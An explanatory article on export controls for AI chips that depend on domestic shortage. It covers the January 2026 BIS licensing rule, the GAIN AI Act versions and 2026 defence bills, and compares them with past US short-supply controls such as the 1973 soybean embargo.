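# Export controls on AI chips and model weights that depend on domestic shortage or price

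## What is an export control triggered by shortage or price?

An export control is a government restriction on sending goods, software or technical knowledge out of a country. Most export controls apply until the government removes them. A control triggered by shortage or price applies only while buyers at home cannot get enough of a good or have to pay more than a stated price for it. Governments have used such controls for food, fuel and raw materials. The idea now extends to AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run artificial intelligence systems.

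An American company might order servers built around the B300, one of the fastest chips from Nvidia, the Californian firm that leads this market. In November 2026 the Taiwanese newspaper *Commercial Times* put the wait for new B300 orders at 26 to 40 weeks, in a report relayed by Sina Finance (2026). If Nvidia kept shipping B300s to an overseas data centre in the meantime, a shortage-triggered rule would stop those shipments once the American wait passed some limit, perhaps 26 weeks, and allow them again when the wait returned to normal. If the rule worked, the American company would move up the queue.

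Buyers face waits like the one in this example. In *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, Martin (2026) quoted a director at a large technology reseller who has to tell customers that their machines may take eight to twelve months. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors in August that customers' forecasts pointed to 100 percent growth the following year. The company expected about 70 percent because its suppliers could not keep up. Martin estimates the unmet demand at more than $100 billion.

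The foreign half of the example fits less well, at least for China, the main concern of American chip policy. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" to China of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By November, Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China, according to the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The overseas data centre is therefore more likely to be in a friendly country, which matters a lot for what the rule is supposed to achieve.

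### Security and supply

Governments restrict exports to deny a rival some capability or to keep scarce goods at home. The Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* recounts that the U.S. Export Control Act of 1949 allowed controls for reasons of short supply, foreign policy and national security. Wallerstein and Snyder, in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, point out that just after the Second World War officials hardly distinguished short supply from national security. Chemicals, food and raw materials were scarce worldwide, and national security largely meant a secure supply of them. During the Cold War, the main purpose of export control became denying technology to the Soviet bloc, and short supply became a minor one.

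Protecting domestic supply and protecting national security call for opposite decisions in two situations. When chips are plentiful and the buyer is a Chinese laboratory, a supply rule allows the sale and a security rule blocks it. When chips are scarce and the buyer is a Canadian university, the supply rule blocks the sale and the security rule allows it. The rules agree only when a rival wants chips during a shortage or a friend wants them during a glut. If a control on a rival depends on a shortage, new factories and shorter waiting times will therefore remove an obstacle to arming that rival, even if it is as much of a threat as before.

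American policy nonetheless mixes the aims. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January 2026 rule, requires exporters of certain chips to China to certify that American supply is sufficient, and it justifies its conditions on national security grounds. Part of the reasoning is that China's computing capabilities should not exceed those of the United States. There is also a commercial motive. In a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) press release, Kessler defended the sales by saying they "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". A government that saw no benefit in exporting could ban exports outright and would not need a trigger.

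The supply aim also rests on the premise, disputed by the industry, that each chip sold abroad leaves one fewer for buyers at home. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, defended this premise in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. He argued that demand for chips has exceeded supply since 2022, so every chip sold to China would have meant one fewer for customers elsewhere. Nvidia said in 2025 that sales of the H20, a slower chip made for China, had no effect on its supply of other products. Kress's statements of 2026 make it hard to maintain that Nvidia has no shortage, but they don't establish whether a particular exported chip displaces a domestic one. That depends on whether the two compete for the same factory time and parts.

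### The instruments

A ban, the bluntest control, stops all exports of a good or all exports to certain countries. A quota allows exports up to a fixed amount or a fixed share of domestic sales. A licence permits a particular export, so officials decide sale by sale. An export tax leaves the decision to the seller but makes foreign sales less profitable. The United States came close to an export tax in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the government (JD Supra, 2026).

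A right of first refusal obliges the seller to offer the goods to domestic buyers first and export only what they decline. The GAIN AI Act, a bill before Congress in 2025, would have introduced one for AI chips. Officials would not have to work out how many chips the country can spare, as they do under a quota, because domestic buyers reveal this by ordering or declining. However, buyers may order more than they need if they expect the shortage to last.

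Any of these instruments can apply permanently or only during a shortage. A government can also combine the two approaches, for instance by always requiring licences but tightening the standard for granting them when chips run short. American practice on AI chips is closest to this combination.

### How a licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of civilian goods that also have military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorizes it to keep a list of controlled items and require licences for them. ECRA also exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments before a rule takes effect. The January 2026 rule took effect the day it was published. A shortage may begin and end before ordinary rulemaking is finished, so this speed would be useful for a control triggered by shortage.

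An exporter must first determine how the rules classify the chip. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform in a second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. If a chip can handle several lengths, the highest result counts. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. The January 2026 rule eased the policy on exports to China only for chips with a TPP below 21,000, and it set a separate limit on how fast the chip exchanges data with its memory. The H200 falls within both limits, but the B300 is far too fast to qualify.

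The exporter then applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), naming the chip, the recipient and the intended use, and BIS reviews the application with other government departments. Under a *presumption of denial*, officials refuse the application unless the applicant shows why the sale deserves an exception. Under *case-by-case review*, they weigh the facts of each sale without a default answer. Approval is still not guaranteed, but BIS officials expected about 100 more applications a year after the change to case-by-case review, because companies are more willing to apply when refusal is not the default.

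A licence permits a shipment but does not require one, so approved chips may still be unshipped when a shortage begins. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports on records that a House committee released in November 2026. They list approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, in entries marked "Approved, not shipped". If a shortage trigger stops only new licences, a large volume of already approved chips can still leave during the shortage. If it also suspends existing licences, it interrupts contracts that buyers and sellers have relied on.

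### Measure, threshold and ending

A conditional rule needs a measure, a level at which the restriction starts, and a way to end the restriction. The measure might be the delivery time for new orders, the backlog (domestic orders that sellers cannot fill within normal delivery times), or the hourly price of renting a chip. A *supply condition* allows an export only once domestic buyers are adequately supplied. A *price trigger* starts or stops the restriction at a stated price or a stated change in price. The American rules and bills on AI chips use supply conditions, and none appears to use a price trigger.

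Whether the restriction applies can depend on how officials measure shortage. The *Commercial Times* figures cover new orders. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks*, noted from the same report that shipments against existing orders remained mostly on schedule. Officials would therefore find a severe shortage if they used quoted waits for new orders, but little sign of one if they counted late deliveries. Quoted waits also vary by seller. A sales executive told Martin that some server makers quote 12 to 16 weeks, while Supermicro can ship certain models in about two. With a ten-week threshold, whether the restriction applied would depend on which sellers officials asked.

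Delivery times can also lengthen for reasons other than demand. In late November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt all server shipments while it rechecked their compliance with export rules (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts All Server Shipments for Export Compliance Re-Checks*). A trigger tied to delivery times would count such a halt as a shortage, and might then restrict exports because of a delay that export controls had caused.

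The restriction might end when the measure falls below the threshold, when an official finds that the shortage is over, or on a fixed date unless someone renews it (a "sunset"). If it starts and ends at the same level, it may switch on and off repeatedly as the wait moves between 25 and 27 weeks. A lower level for ending it, say 16 weeks, would make it more stable but keep exports restricted for longer. A fixed date is the simplest to administer. The Bureau of Industry and Security used one in November 2025 for the opposite purpose, when its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) paused a restriction on the affiliates of blacklisted companies. But a fixed date doesn't depend on supply, so it can arrive in the middle of a shortage.

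### From design to data centre

An AI chip reaches its user in four steps. An American company such as Nvidia or AMD designs it. A contract manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, etches the circuits into silicon and packages the processor with stacks of fast memory from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Next, a server builder fits the chips into machines with power, cooling and networking. Finally, a data centre operator installs the machines and uses them or rents them out.

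A shortage can begin at any of these steps. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) attributed shortages to memory and packaging, and Nvidia has named memory as its largest constraint. If memory runs short, making an export chip that no American buyer wants may use up memory that could have gone into a chip that many want. A rule that compares foreign and domestic orders for the same chip would miss this competition for memory between different chips.

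American export law also covers some goods that never enter the United States. A B300 can travel from a Taiwanese factory to a Taiwanese server plant and on to a data centre in Norway, and a law that covered only goods leaving American ports would miss it. The law therefore applies to the *reexport*, a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, and to the transfer of an item between parties within a foreign country. The foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to many goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips when it revised its regulations in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

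Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that the January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, while reexports to China and shipments there from other countries still face a presumption of denial. The rule also requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test samples from each shipment. In practice, a chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese customer has to pass through the United States first, where officials can at least count the chips.

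A buyer's ownership can matter as much as its location. BIS requires a licence to send advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent even when the company is outside China, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains. A supply rule must also specify whether ownership or location makes a buyer domestic. For example, an American cloud company's data centre in Norway is domestic by ownership but foreign by location. The January rule uses location and protects customers in the United States who will use the chips there.

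With *remote access*, a customer in one country uses chips in another over a network. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power in this way was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 TPP, the equivalent of about 760 H200s, to companies based in China and certain other countries. The stated aim is to stop evasion of the existing security controls, but remote access also affects supply, because a foreign customer who rents chips in Ohio leaves fewer for American renters.

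*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Unlike chips, they are stored as a file, so a company that sends a copy abroad still has the original.

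## Which American rules and bills already tie AI chip exports to domestic supply?

One American rule already makes AI chip exports depend on domestic supply, and members of Congress have proposed several versions of a stricter law. The rule, a January 2026 revision by the Bureau of Industry and Security, covers H200-class chips going to China and Macau. Congress left the proposed law, the GAIN AI Act, out of its annual defence bill in December 2025. Neither sets a price at which exports stop or resume, and both keep the ordinary security review, so officials can refuse a sale even when American buyers have all the chips they want.

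### The January 2026 rule

The rule applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth (the speed of data exchange with memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. In many AI tasks, bandwidth limits speed more than the processor does. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 is well inside both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. The MI325X only just fits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. According to *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), by the law firm Willkie, the rule seems narrowly tailored to these two products. It covers only chips that were on commercial sale in the United States when BIS issued it, so a chip launched later would not qualify even if it met both limits.

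To get case-by-case review, the exporter has to certify a list of facts and promises. Most concern security, such as that the buyer is not a military user and that it screens the customers who rent its chips. The supply conditions are promises not to delay American orders or divert factory capacity, and a cap on the volume exported. An application without the certificate faces a presumption of denial unless the exporter commits to providing the certificate before the chips leave, so BIS can approve a licence before seeing any evidence about supply.

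### The promise not to delay American orders

The exporter must show that American supply is sufficient, and that exports under the licence "will not be filled if doing so would result in any delay" to an American order. Both existing and new orders count if the customer is in the United States and will use the chips there.

The promise covers orders for any of the exporter's "advanced-node" chips, not just the model it wants to export. The export regulations define an advanced node by manufacturing process, and for processors the category includes roughly everything at 16 nanometres or finer, including Nvidia's B300 and its recent gaming cards. If making H200s for China delayed a Texas hospital's B300 servers, Nvidia would have to hold back the H200s even if no American wanted one. The clause can therefore apply when different chips compete for shared parts such as memory.

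The condition also appears to apply to chips that BIS has already approved for export. The exporter promises not to *fill* an export that would cause a delay, and it fills exports over months. A company that received a licence for 50,000 H200s in March, and had shipped 20,000 when a shortage developed in July, would have to stop shipping. The regulatory text, which is binding, is worded as a promise about future conduct. BIS's introduction to the rule words the condition more like a statement of fact about supply, which an exporter might read as applying only on the day of the application.

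An export breaks the promise only if it causes the delay, so a waiting list alone doesn't break it. Nvidia could have thousands of late B300 orders and still certify truthfully if the B300 were waiting for a part that the H200 doesn't use. Exports of H200s already in a warehouse would be even easier to defend, since selling them takes nothing from B300 production.

The other qualification is that the exporter may take "normal lead times" into account, and BIS gave no number for what is normal. If waits of 26 to 40 weeks last long enough for the industry to regard them as normal, a B300 that arrives after 39 weeks would count as on time, and the promise would become easier to keep as the shortage went on. The exporter makes these judgements first, at its own legal risk. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, warned that collecting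 the information needed even to apply would be costly.

### Factory capacity

The exporter must also certify that its Chinese orders will not divert foundry capacity (production time at contract chipmakers such as TSMC) from chips for American end users. The clause covers foundries anywhere in the world and protects any company's chips made with a similar or more advanced manufacturing process. For example, Nvidia may not fill a Chinese order using a TSMC production slot that would otherwise have gone to an AMD processor bound for Ohio.

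Nvidia knows how it would have divided its own allocation between the H200 and the B300. It can hardly know what TSMC would have done with a slot that Nvidia gave up, because that depends on TSMC's negotiations with Nvidia's competitors. An honest exporter can therefore certify the part about its own production with some confidence, but the rest is mostly guesswork.

Memory is Nvidia's largest constraint, but the memory companies make it in their own plants, not in TSMC's. On a narrow reading of "foundry capacity", an export that used up scarce memory would not breach this clause. It could still breach the promise not to delay American orders, which applies whatever the cause of the delay.

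### The 50 percent cap

The volume of a chip exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the volume shipped to customers in the United States for use there. BIS measures both volumes in total processing performance (TPP), but counting chips would give the same result because both volumes are of the same chip. The period matters much more. The American total runs from the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the licence application.

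Suppose Nvidia has shipped one million H200s to American customers since launch. At 15,800 TPP each, they total 15.8 billion TPP. Under the cap, Nvidia may export half that amount to China, which is 7.9 billion TPP, or 500,000 H200s. The limit would be the same if 200,000 American orders were waiting on the day Nvidia applied, because the calculation doesn't include waiting orders.

The American total can only grow, so the ceiling never falls. If production then moves to newer chips, and American customers receive only 20,000 H200s in a quarter while the 200,000 orders remain unfilled, the ceiling still rises to 510,000. A ceiling based on the latest quarter's shipments would drop to 10,000. The promise not to delay American orders is the only condition in the rule that responds directly to a current shortage.

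The cap makes more sense as a security measure. It keeps China's stock of a given American chip at no more than half the American stock, in line with the rule's stated security aim. It also stops companies from selling a chip only in China, as Nvidia did with the H20, because a chip with no American shipments has a cap of zero.

### What happened to the licences

Companies asked for permission to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The US approved more than 879,000, about 26 percent of the chips requested. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) listed 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

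The remaining 2.5 million were not necessarily refused, because applications could also be pending or withdrawn. If all the approved chips had been H200s, the cap would have required about 1.76 million H200s to have already shipped to American customers. Approving the full 3.4 million would have required 6.8 million. The cap may have limited exports, given the scale of the requests, but these totals can't confirm it because they combine Nvidia's chips with AMD's and include approvals from December 2025, before the January rule.

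No refusal on grounds of American supply has come to light, and the committee's announcement mentions none. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because licensing records are normally confidential. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, had to use a special power under ECRA to publish these records, and the committee called the release the most detailed in the law's history. An exporter that could not honestly sign the certificate might also not apply, in which case there would be no refusal to record.

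BIS approved H200 exports to China during a period in which, by most accounts, American demand for advanced chips exceeded supply. Officials may have accepted that the exports would not delay other orders, postponed the question until shipment, as the rule permits, or considered it only briefly. Kessler pressed staff to speed up the approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. A hurried review leaves little time to examine whether exports to China would delay American orders.

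Few of the approved chips had shipped by mid-July, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Chinese restrictions were at least partly responsible. Beijing was issuing its own import licences case by case, and it required ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of their American-licensed chips outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

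Shipments then picked up and stopped again. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, or roughly 9 percent of the approved total. Kress, by then the interim chief executive, gave no reason for the halt in November. The supply certificate could have contributed, but so could Chinese policy, weak demand or the political dispute over the sales.

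Nvidia had a commercial reason to serve Americans first even without the rule. When Trump announced the policy, Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions* relayed an account from two people familiar with the company's supply chain, who said Nvidia had given H200 production a low priority in favour of more profitable orders from large American cloud companies and allied governments. Chinese buyers might therefore be served last. If the account is right, it supports the premise that the chips compete for production, but also suggests that a supply condition may often require what the seller would do anyway.

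### The GAIN AI Act

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act would have made the priority for Americans a legal right. John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 31 October 2025 as H.R. 5885 (*GAIN AI Act of 2025*, 2025).

The bill would require a licence to send advanced data-centre chips to any entity that is located in a "country of concern" or has its headquarters or ultimate parent company there. These countries include China and others under American arms embargoes. The applicant would have to certify that it had given American buyers a right of first refusal. BIS would have to deny any application without this certification, whereas the January rule gives officials discretion.

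To sell 10,000 H200s to a Chinese company, Nvidia would first have to publish a notice and give Americans at least 15 days to inquire. If a university asked for 400 of the chips on the terms Nvidia had offered, it would then have 15 business days to take "material steps" towards completing the purchase, which might mean signing a contract or arranging finance. If it did, Nvidia would have to give it preference, leaving at most 9,600 chips for China. The two periods together would take about five weeks if the university asked on the last day.

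The university gets priority but no discount. It has to accept the terms on offer, so it would have to match a high Chinese bid. A separate clause forbids the seller to give foreigners better prices or terms than it gives Americans. Without that clause, a seller could deter American buyers by quoting them higher prices.

#### The backlog test

Nvidia could export the other 9,600 only after certifying that it had no backlog of American requests for the H200 or a "comparable" chip. Under the bill, even a single request from any American counts as a backlog if the seller has not filled it, or will not be able to fill it, within commercially standard delivery times. One overdue order for a single server would therefore block the sale. The request must be an order, a contract or a formal request that states quantity, price and delivery date.

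The bill's test of current backlog is considerably stricter than BIS's promise not to delay American orders. Under the January rule, an exporter can point out that the Chinese sale did not cause the American delay, but under the bill the cause is irrelevant. If a flood at a packaging plant made American orders late, the exporter would have to stop shipping to China, even chips already in a warehouse.

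The seller would also have to certify that it cannot "reasonably foresee" the export leading to a backlog, or to less production capacity for Americans, in the following 12 months. Its knowledge for this purpose includes what it tells its shareholders. After Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that its suppliers could not keep up with demand, it would have had trouble certifying that a large export would cause no delays for Americans, at least if the exported chip used the same scarce parts.

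Because the backlog test is so strict, the public notice would matter less than it seems. In a severe shortage, overdue orders would block the export before any notice went out, and in a glut, few American buyers would respond to one. The notice would mainly help buyers who hadn't ordered chips because they assumed none were available.

A competitor or an opponent of sales to China could also request chips to create a backlog under the bill. BIS would have to write rules for first-refusal requests that a buyer makes in bad faith or does not complete. The definition of a backlog has no similar safeguard, except that a request without a contract must follow ordinary commercial practice, and it does not require the buyer to offer the market price. A formal request for B300s at half price might therefore count as evidence of a shortage, unless the regulations excluded it.

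#### Who would get the chips

The bill expressly denies BIS and every other federal agency the power to allocate chips to one American buyer over another. That avoids federal rationing, but Nvidia could sell all 10,000 chips to a large cloud company and none to the university. The bill's sponsors promoted it partly as a help to small buyers, but it would not have guaranteed them anything.

Under the January rule, BIS counts only chips for use in the United States. The House bill gives priority to "United States persons" even if they install the chips abroad, so an American cloud company buying for a data centre in Norway would have first refusal over a Chinese buyer.

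Another part of the bill would make such foreign projects easier. A "trusted United States person" could send chips to countries that are not of concern without the licences that current rules may require, as long as it kept ownership and control of them. To qualify, a company would need strong security and an annual audit, and investors from countries of concern could own no more than 10 percent of it. It could not place more than half of its total computing power abroad. A company with the equivalent of one million H200s could therefore operate up to 500,000 of them outside the United States, even if other Americans were waiting for chips.

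The act would therefore restrict sales to China during a shortage but make it easier to ship chips to friendly countries. The restriction might have freed many chips in 2025, when China was a large potential market. It would free few when Nvidia sends almost nothing to China.

### The Senate versions

The House bill was milder than the amendment that began the campaign, which the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren submitted to the Senate's defence bill on 2 September 2025. The amendment, printed in the Congressional Record as *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), would have required a licence to export advanced chips to most of the world, with exceptions for certain groups of allied and partner countries. The right of first refusal would have applied only to sales to embargoed countries and to any country that hosts, or intends to host, their military or intelligence facilities.

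Sellers would have had to disclose the price and quantity of each planned sale on a government portal. Americans would have had 15 business days to respond, and BIS could have combined small requests to match a large consignment. The portal would have been more useful to a small laboratory than the House bill's notice, whose contents the House left to regulations. But it would also have shown Nvidia's competitors what its Chinese customers were paying.

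The amendment also included a non-binding "sense of Congress" that separated security from supply unusually clearly. It called for the United States to deny licences for the most powerful chips, including those with a TPP of 4,800 or more. By this standard the H200, at more than three times the threshold, would have been too powerful to sell to China whether or not there was a shortage. The statement also called for restricting sales of weaker chips to countries of concern for as long as American buyers were waiting for the same chips. This second part is the closest that any of these texts comes to a temporary export control with a stated end.

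| | Bureau of Industry and Security rule, January 2026 | Congressional Record text, September 2025 | U.S. House of Representatives bill, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected buyers | Customers in the US, for use there | US persons | US persons |
| Current shortage | Export must not delay orders for any of the seller's advanced-node chips | No backlog for the same or a comparable chip | The same, with backlog defined |
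| Future shortage | New orders count | No foreseeable backlog, with no time limit | None reasonably foreseeable within 12 months |
| Public notice | None | Price and quantity; 15 business days to request | At least 15 days to inquire |
| Volume limit | 50 percent of cumulative US shipments | None | None |
| Exemption for trusted US companies | None | None | Yes |

Banks and Warren later joined four other senators from both parties in a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). It adopted the House bill's 12-month horizon and exemption for trusted companies, and it addressed some of the industry's complaints. Sellers would not have to publish customers' names, contract terms, delivery schedules or prices. The text did not explain how a buyer could decide whether to accept an offer without knowing the price, so the regulations would have needed a way to give buyers the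 price confidentially. The bill also excluded chips that a company designs and makes only for its own use, which matters to cloud companies with their own processors.

The same bill gave a better definition of a comparable chip, as one that relies on a "substantially similar production process, infrastructure, or supply". Under the House wording, Nvidia could have argued that a slow export chip is not comparable to a B300 because no buyer would accept one in place of the other. The Senate definition depends on whether the two chips draw on the same production resources, which determines whether exporting one delays the other.

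### The dispute over the act

The sponsors argued in the September amendment that demand for advanced chips far exceeded supply, that Americans were waiting many months, and that production for embargoed countries was taking up capacity that could have served them. They named startups, small businesses and universities as the buyers who should benefit. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group that favours stronger AI policy, campaigned for the act on similar grounds. The sponsors' demand is modest in one respect, since it would put American buyers ahead of Chinese companies only if they will pay the going price.

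Nvidia replied in September 2025 that the act addressed a nonexistent problem, because the company never deprived American customers to serve others. Its own forecasts have since shown a shortage, but it is still unclear whether sales to China add to it. Some of the H20 chips at issue in 2025 were already in stock, so selling them would use no new production capacity. Making new chips for export does use capacity, and the account of Nvidia holding back the H200 in favour of American orders suggests that this can reduce domestic supply. Testing whether an export uses scarce capacity would answer Nvidia's objection better than the House bill's flat ban during any backlog.

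Nvidia also compared the act to the AI diffusion rule, a Biden administration plan to limit chip sales to most countries, which the Trump administration abandoned in 2025. The comparison fits the September amendment to some extent, because its licence requirement covered nearly the whole world, but it barely fits the House bill, which applied the new requirement only to countries of concern and loosened the rules for trusted American companies elsewhere.

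John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution argued that the act would undermine the American lead in AI that it was meant to protect. American chipmakers can spend the money they earn abroad on research, and foreign customers who can't rely on delivery may turn to other suppliers. The notice period alone would probably not drive many away, since five weeks is short compared with a wait of six months or more. The backlog test is a more serious problem because a foreign customer placing an order could not know whether some unrelated American order would be late when its own chips were ready.

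The buyers are mainly Chinese, and supporters of strict controls would regard lost sales to them as an advantage. Nvidia would lose little revenue during a real shortage, because it could sell the same production capacity to other customers. It would lose more if demand fell and a few disputed American orders continued to block exports.

White House officials also opposed the act. According to Lawfare, their broader policy rests on the view that strict controls have helped Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon win customers while costing American companies revenue. That argument concerns sales to China in general and doesn't address the complaint that Americans are waiting for chips. The administration seems to have accepted that complaint in part. Weeks after Congress dropped the act, BIS added its own supply certificate to the January rule. The act would have banned exports during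 any backlog, whereas the rule tests whether exports cause domestic shortages and lets officials judge each case.

Microsoft backed the act, and press reports in November 2025 said that Amazon did too. Both buy enormous numbers of Nvidia's chips, so they have direct experience of supply. They also stood to gain more than most, because they could respond to any notice, the government could not favour smaller buyers over them, and the exemption for trusted companies would simplify their projects abroad. Their support is good evidence that the act would have moved large American buyers up the queue, but it is little evidence of how the act would have affected startups and universities.

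### From one defence bill to the next

Sponsors attached the GAIN AI Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law to which members of Congress attach many unrelated measures. The Senate passed its fiscal 2026 bill in October 2025 with a version of the act in it, but the House bill had no equivalent. Nvidia and the White House lobbied against the provision while negotiators merged the two bills, and the final text in December did not include it. Trump announced the H200 sales to China on 8 December.

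On 8 December 2026, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill for fiscal 2027. It includes the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. Congress was expected to pass the new controls within days, with bipartisan support.

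As press reports and earlier drafts describe them, the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act restrict exports for security reasons and contain no stated supply condition. The Chip Security Act concerns ways to detect whether chips have gone to forbidden places, and the MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips. The AI Overwatch Act is the closest in subject to the GAIN AI Act. The version Mast introduced in December 2025 would require an individual licence for each export of advanced chips to countries of concern, end existing authorisations, and let Congress block a sale by joint resolution, according to Digital Policy Alert. Congress would receive advance notice of the sale. Short summaries can leave out a clause in a defence bill, though, and negotiators may have changed the text since.

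The Overwatch proposal seems to keep the GAIN AI Act's easier terms for American companies abroad. According to PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, it too would exempt a "Trusted United States Person" that meets security, ownership and audit requirements, with the same 10 percent limit on ownership from countries of concern. The proposal apparently does not include the GAIN AI Act's right of first refusal for domestic buyers.

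If the final law keeps the clause that ends existing licences, it would cancel approval for any of the 879,000 chips not yet shipped. Exporters would have to apply again, and Congress could then block a sale even if American customers had received all their orders on time.

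## What happened when the United States restricted exports because of shortages?

The United States restricted exports during shortages many times before it applied the idea to AI chips. Most of these controls ended once supply recovered. They had little effect on domestic prices, or only a brief one, and the best known, the 1973 soybean embargo, hurt the country's reputation as a supplier.

GAO's *U.S. Actions Needed To Cope With Commodity Shortages*, a 1974 study by Congress's auditors, lists eleven short-supply export controls between the Korean War and 1970. They covered goods such as polio vaccine, mercury, sugar and nickel, and most lasted one to three years. When a strike hit a company that supplied almost half of the nickel the United States needed, officials immediately stopped licensing nickel exports. They lifted the control a year later, when conditions had improved.

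The longest control, on copper from 1965 to 1970, came closest to depending on price. American producers were rationing copper to their customers at well below the London price, so exporting it was highly profitable. Officials removed the control when the producers' price and the London price converged, although GAO mentions no price gap set in advance.

Political opposition ended the export controls on cattle hides. Ranchers, meat packers and exporters campaigned against a hide quota in 1966, and Congress defunded it after about eight months. When the Commerce Department imposed another control in 1972, Congress ended it within weeks. Sellers lose money when they can't export, so they have a strong reason to fight a control even if it benefits other domestic industries.

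### The soybean embargo of 1973

Soybeans were the main source of feed for American livestock, and in 1973 farmers around the world were short of protein feed. Exports of Peruvian fishmeal and of Indian and Senegalese peanut meal had fallen, and a weaker dollar made American crops cheap abroad. The price American farmers received for soybeans rose from $3.32 a bushel in June 1972 to $10 in June 1973. The price for July delivery almost reached $13 on 22 June, according to the online magazine Popula.

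The government had made the shortage worse by freezing the retail price of beef and poultry but not the price of soybeans. American farmers, unlike foreign ones, could not pass higher feed costs on to their customers, so they cut their breeding herds and more soybeans went abroad. Some officials believed the export controls would have been unnecessary without the freeze. AI chips are not under a similar price freeze.

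In May 1973, analysts at the Cost of Living Council, which ran the price controls, recommended deciding in advance what level of exports would be critical, so that a "triggering device" would be available. The government had none when the crisis came, and it had no system for counting export orders until President Nixon announced one on 13 June. The first reports put soybean exports 6 percent above the Agriculture Department's estimates and soybean meal exports 27 percent above. On 27 June the Commerce Department banned exports of soybeans, cottonseed and their products. The responsible task force had received a paper comparing ways to run a control, including an auction of export licences, only the day before.

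The order figures were probably too high. About a fifth of the reported contracts named no final destination, and many were between exporters and their own foreign affiliates. Agriculture officials thought traders had ordered more than they needed because they feared a cut, and exporters could cancel without penalty. The GAIN AI Act's backlog test carried a similar risk that the threat of a control would inflate the evidence for imposing it.

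The total ban lasted five days. On 2 July, Commerce began licensing exports of half the unfilled balance of each soybean contract and 40 percent of the unfilled balance of each meal contract. For example, a buyer who had ordered 10,000 tons of soybeans and received 4,000 could get 3,000 of the remaining 6,000. Foreign buyers turned to other feeds and oils, so within days Commerce extended the licensing to 41 more farm products. Later in July it found that supplies were better than expected and agreed to license all shipments due in September. The controls ended on 1 October, when the new crop came in, 96 days after the ban began.

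### Prices and broken contracts

The controls kept 33 million bushels of soybeans at home, about 6 percent of the 519 million that exporters had shipped or contracted to ship that season. They also kept 1.1 million short tons of meal at home. The price farmers received fell from $10 a bushel in June to $6.69 in July, then recovered to $8.99 in August. Cash prices in the wider market fell less, from $10 or $11 in early June to an average of $8.60 in July.

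The controls may not have caused even the smaller fall. Traders had been bidding up prices because they expected controls, and a much larger crop was on its way. After the controls ended, prices stayed unusually high for the season. GAO concluded that the controls had temporarily restrained soybean prices but that their total effect on the American economy was uncertain.

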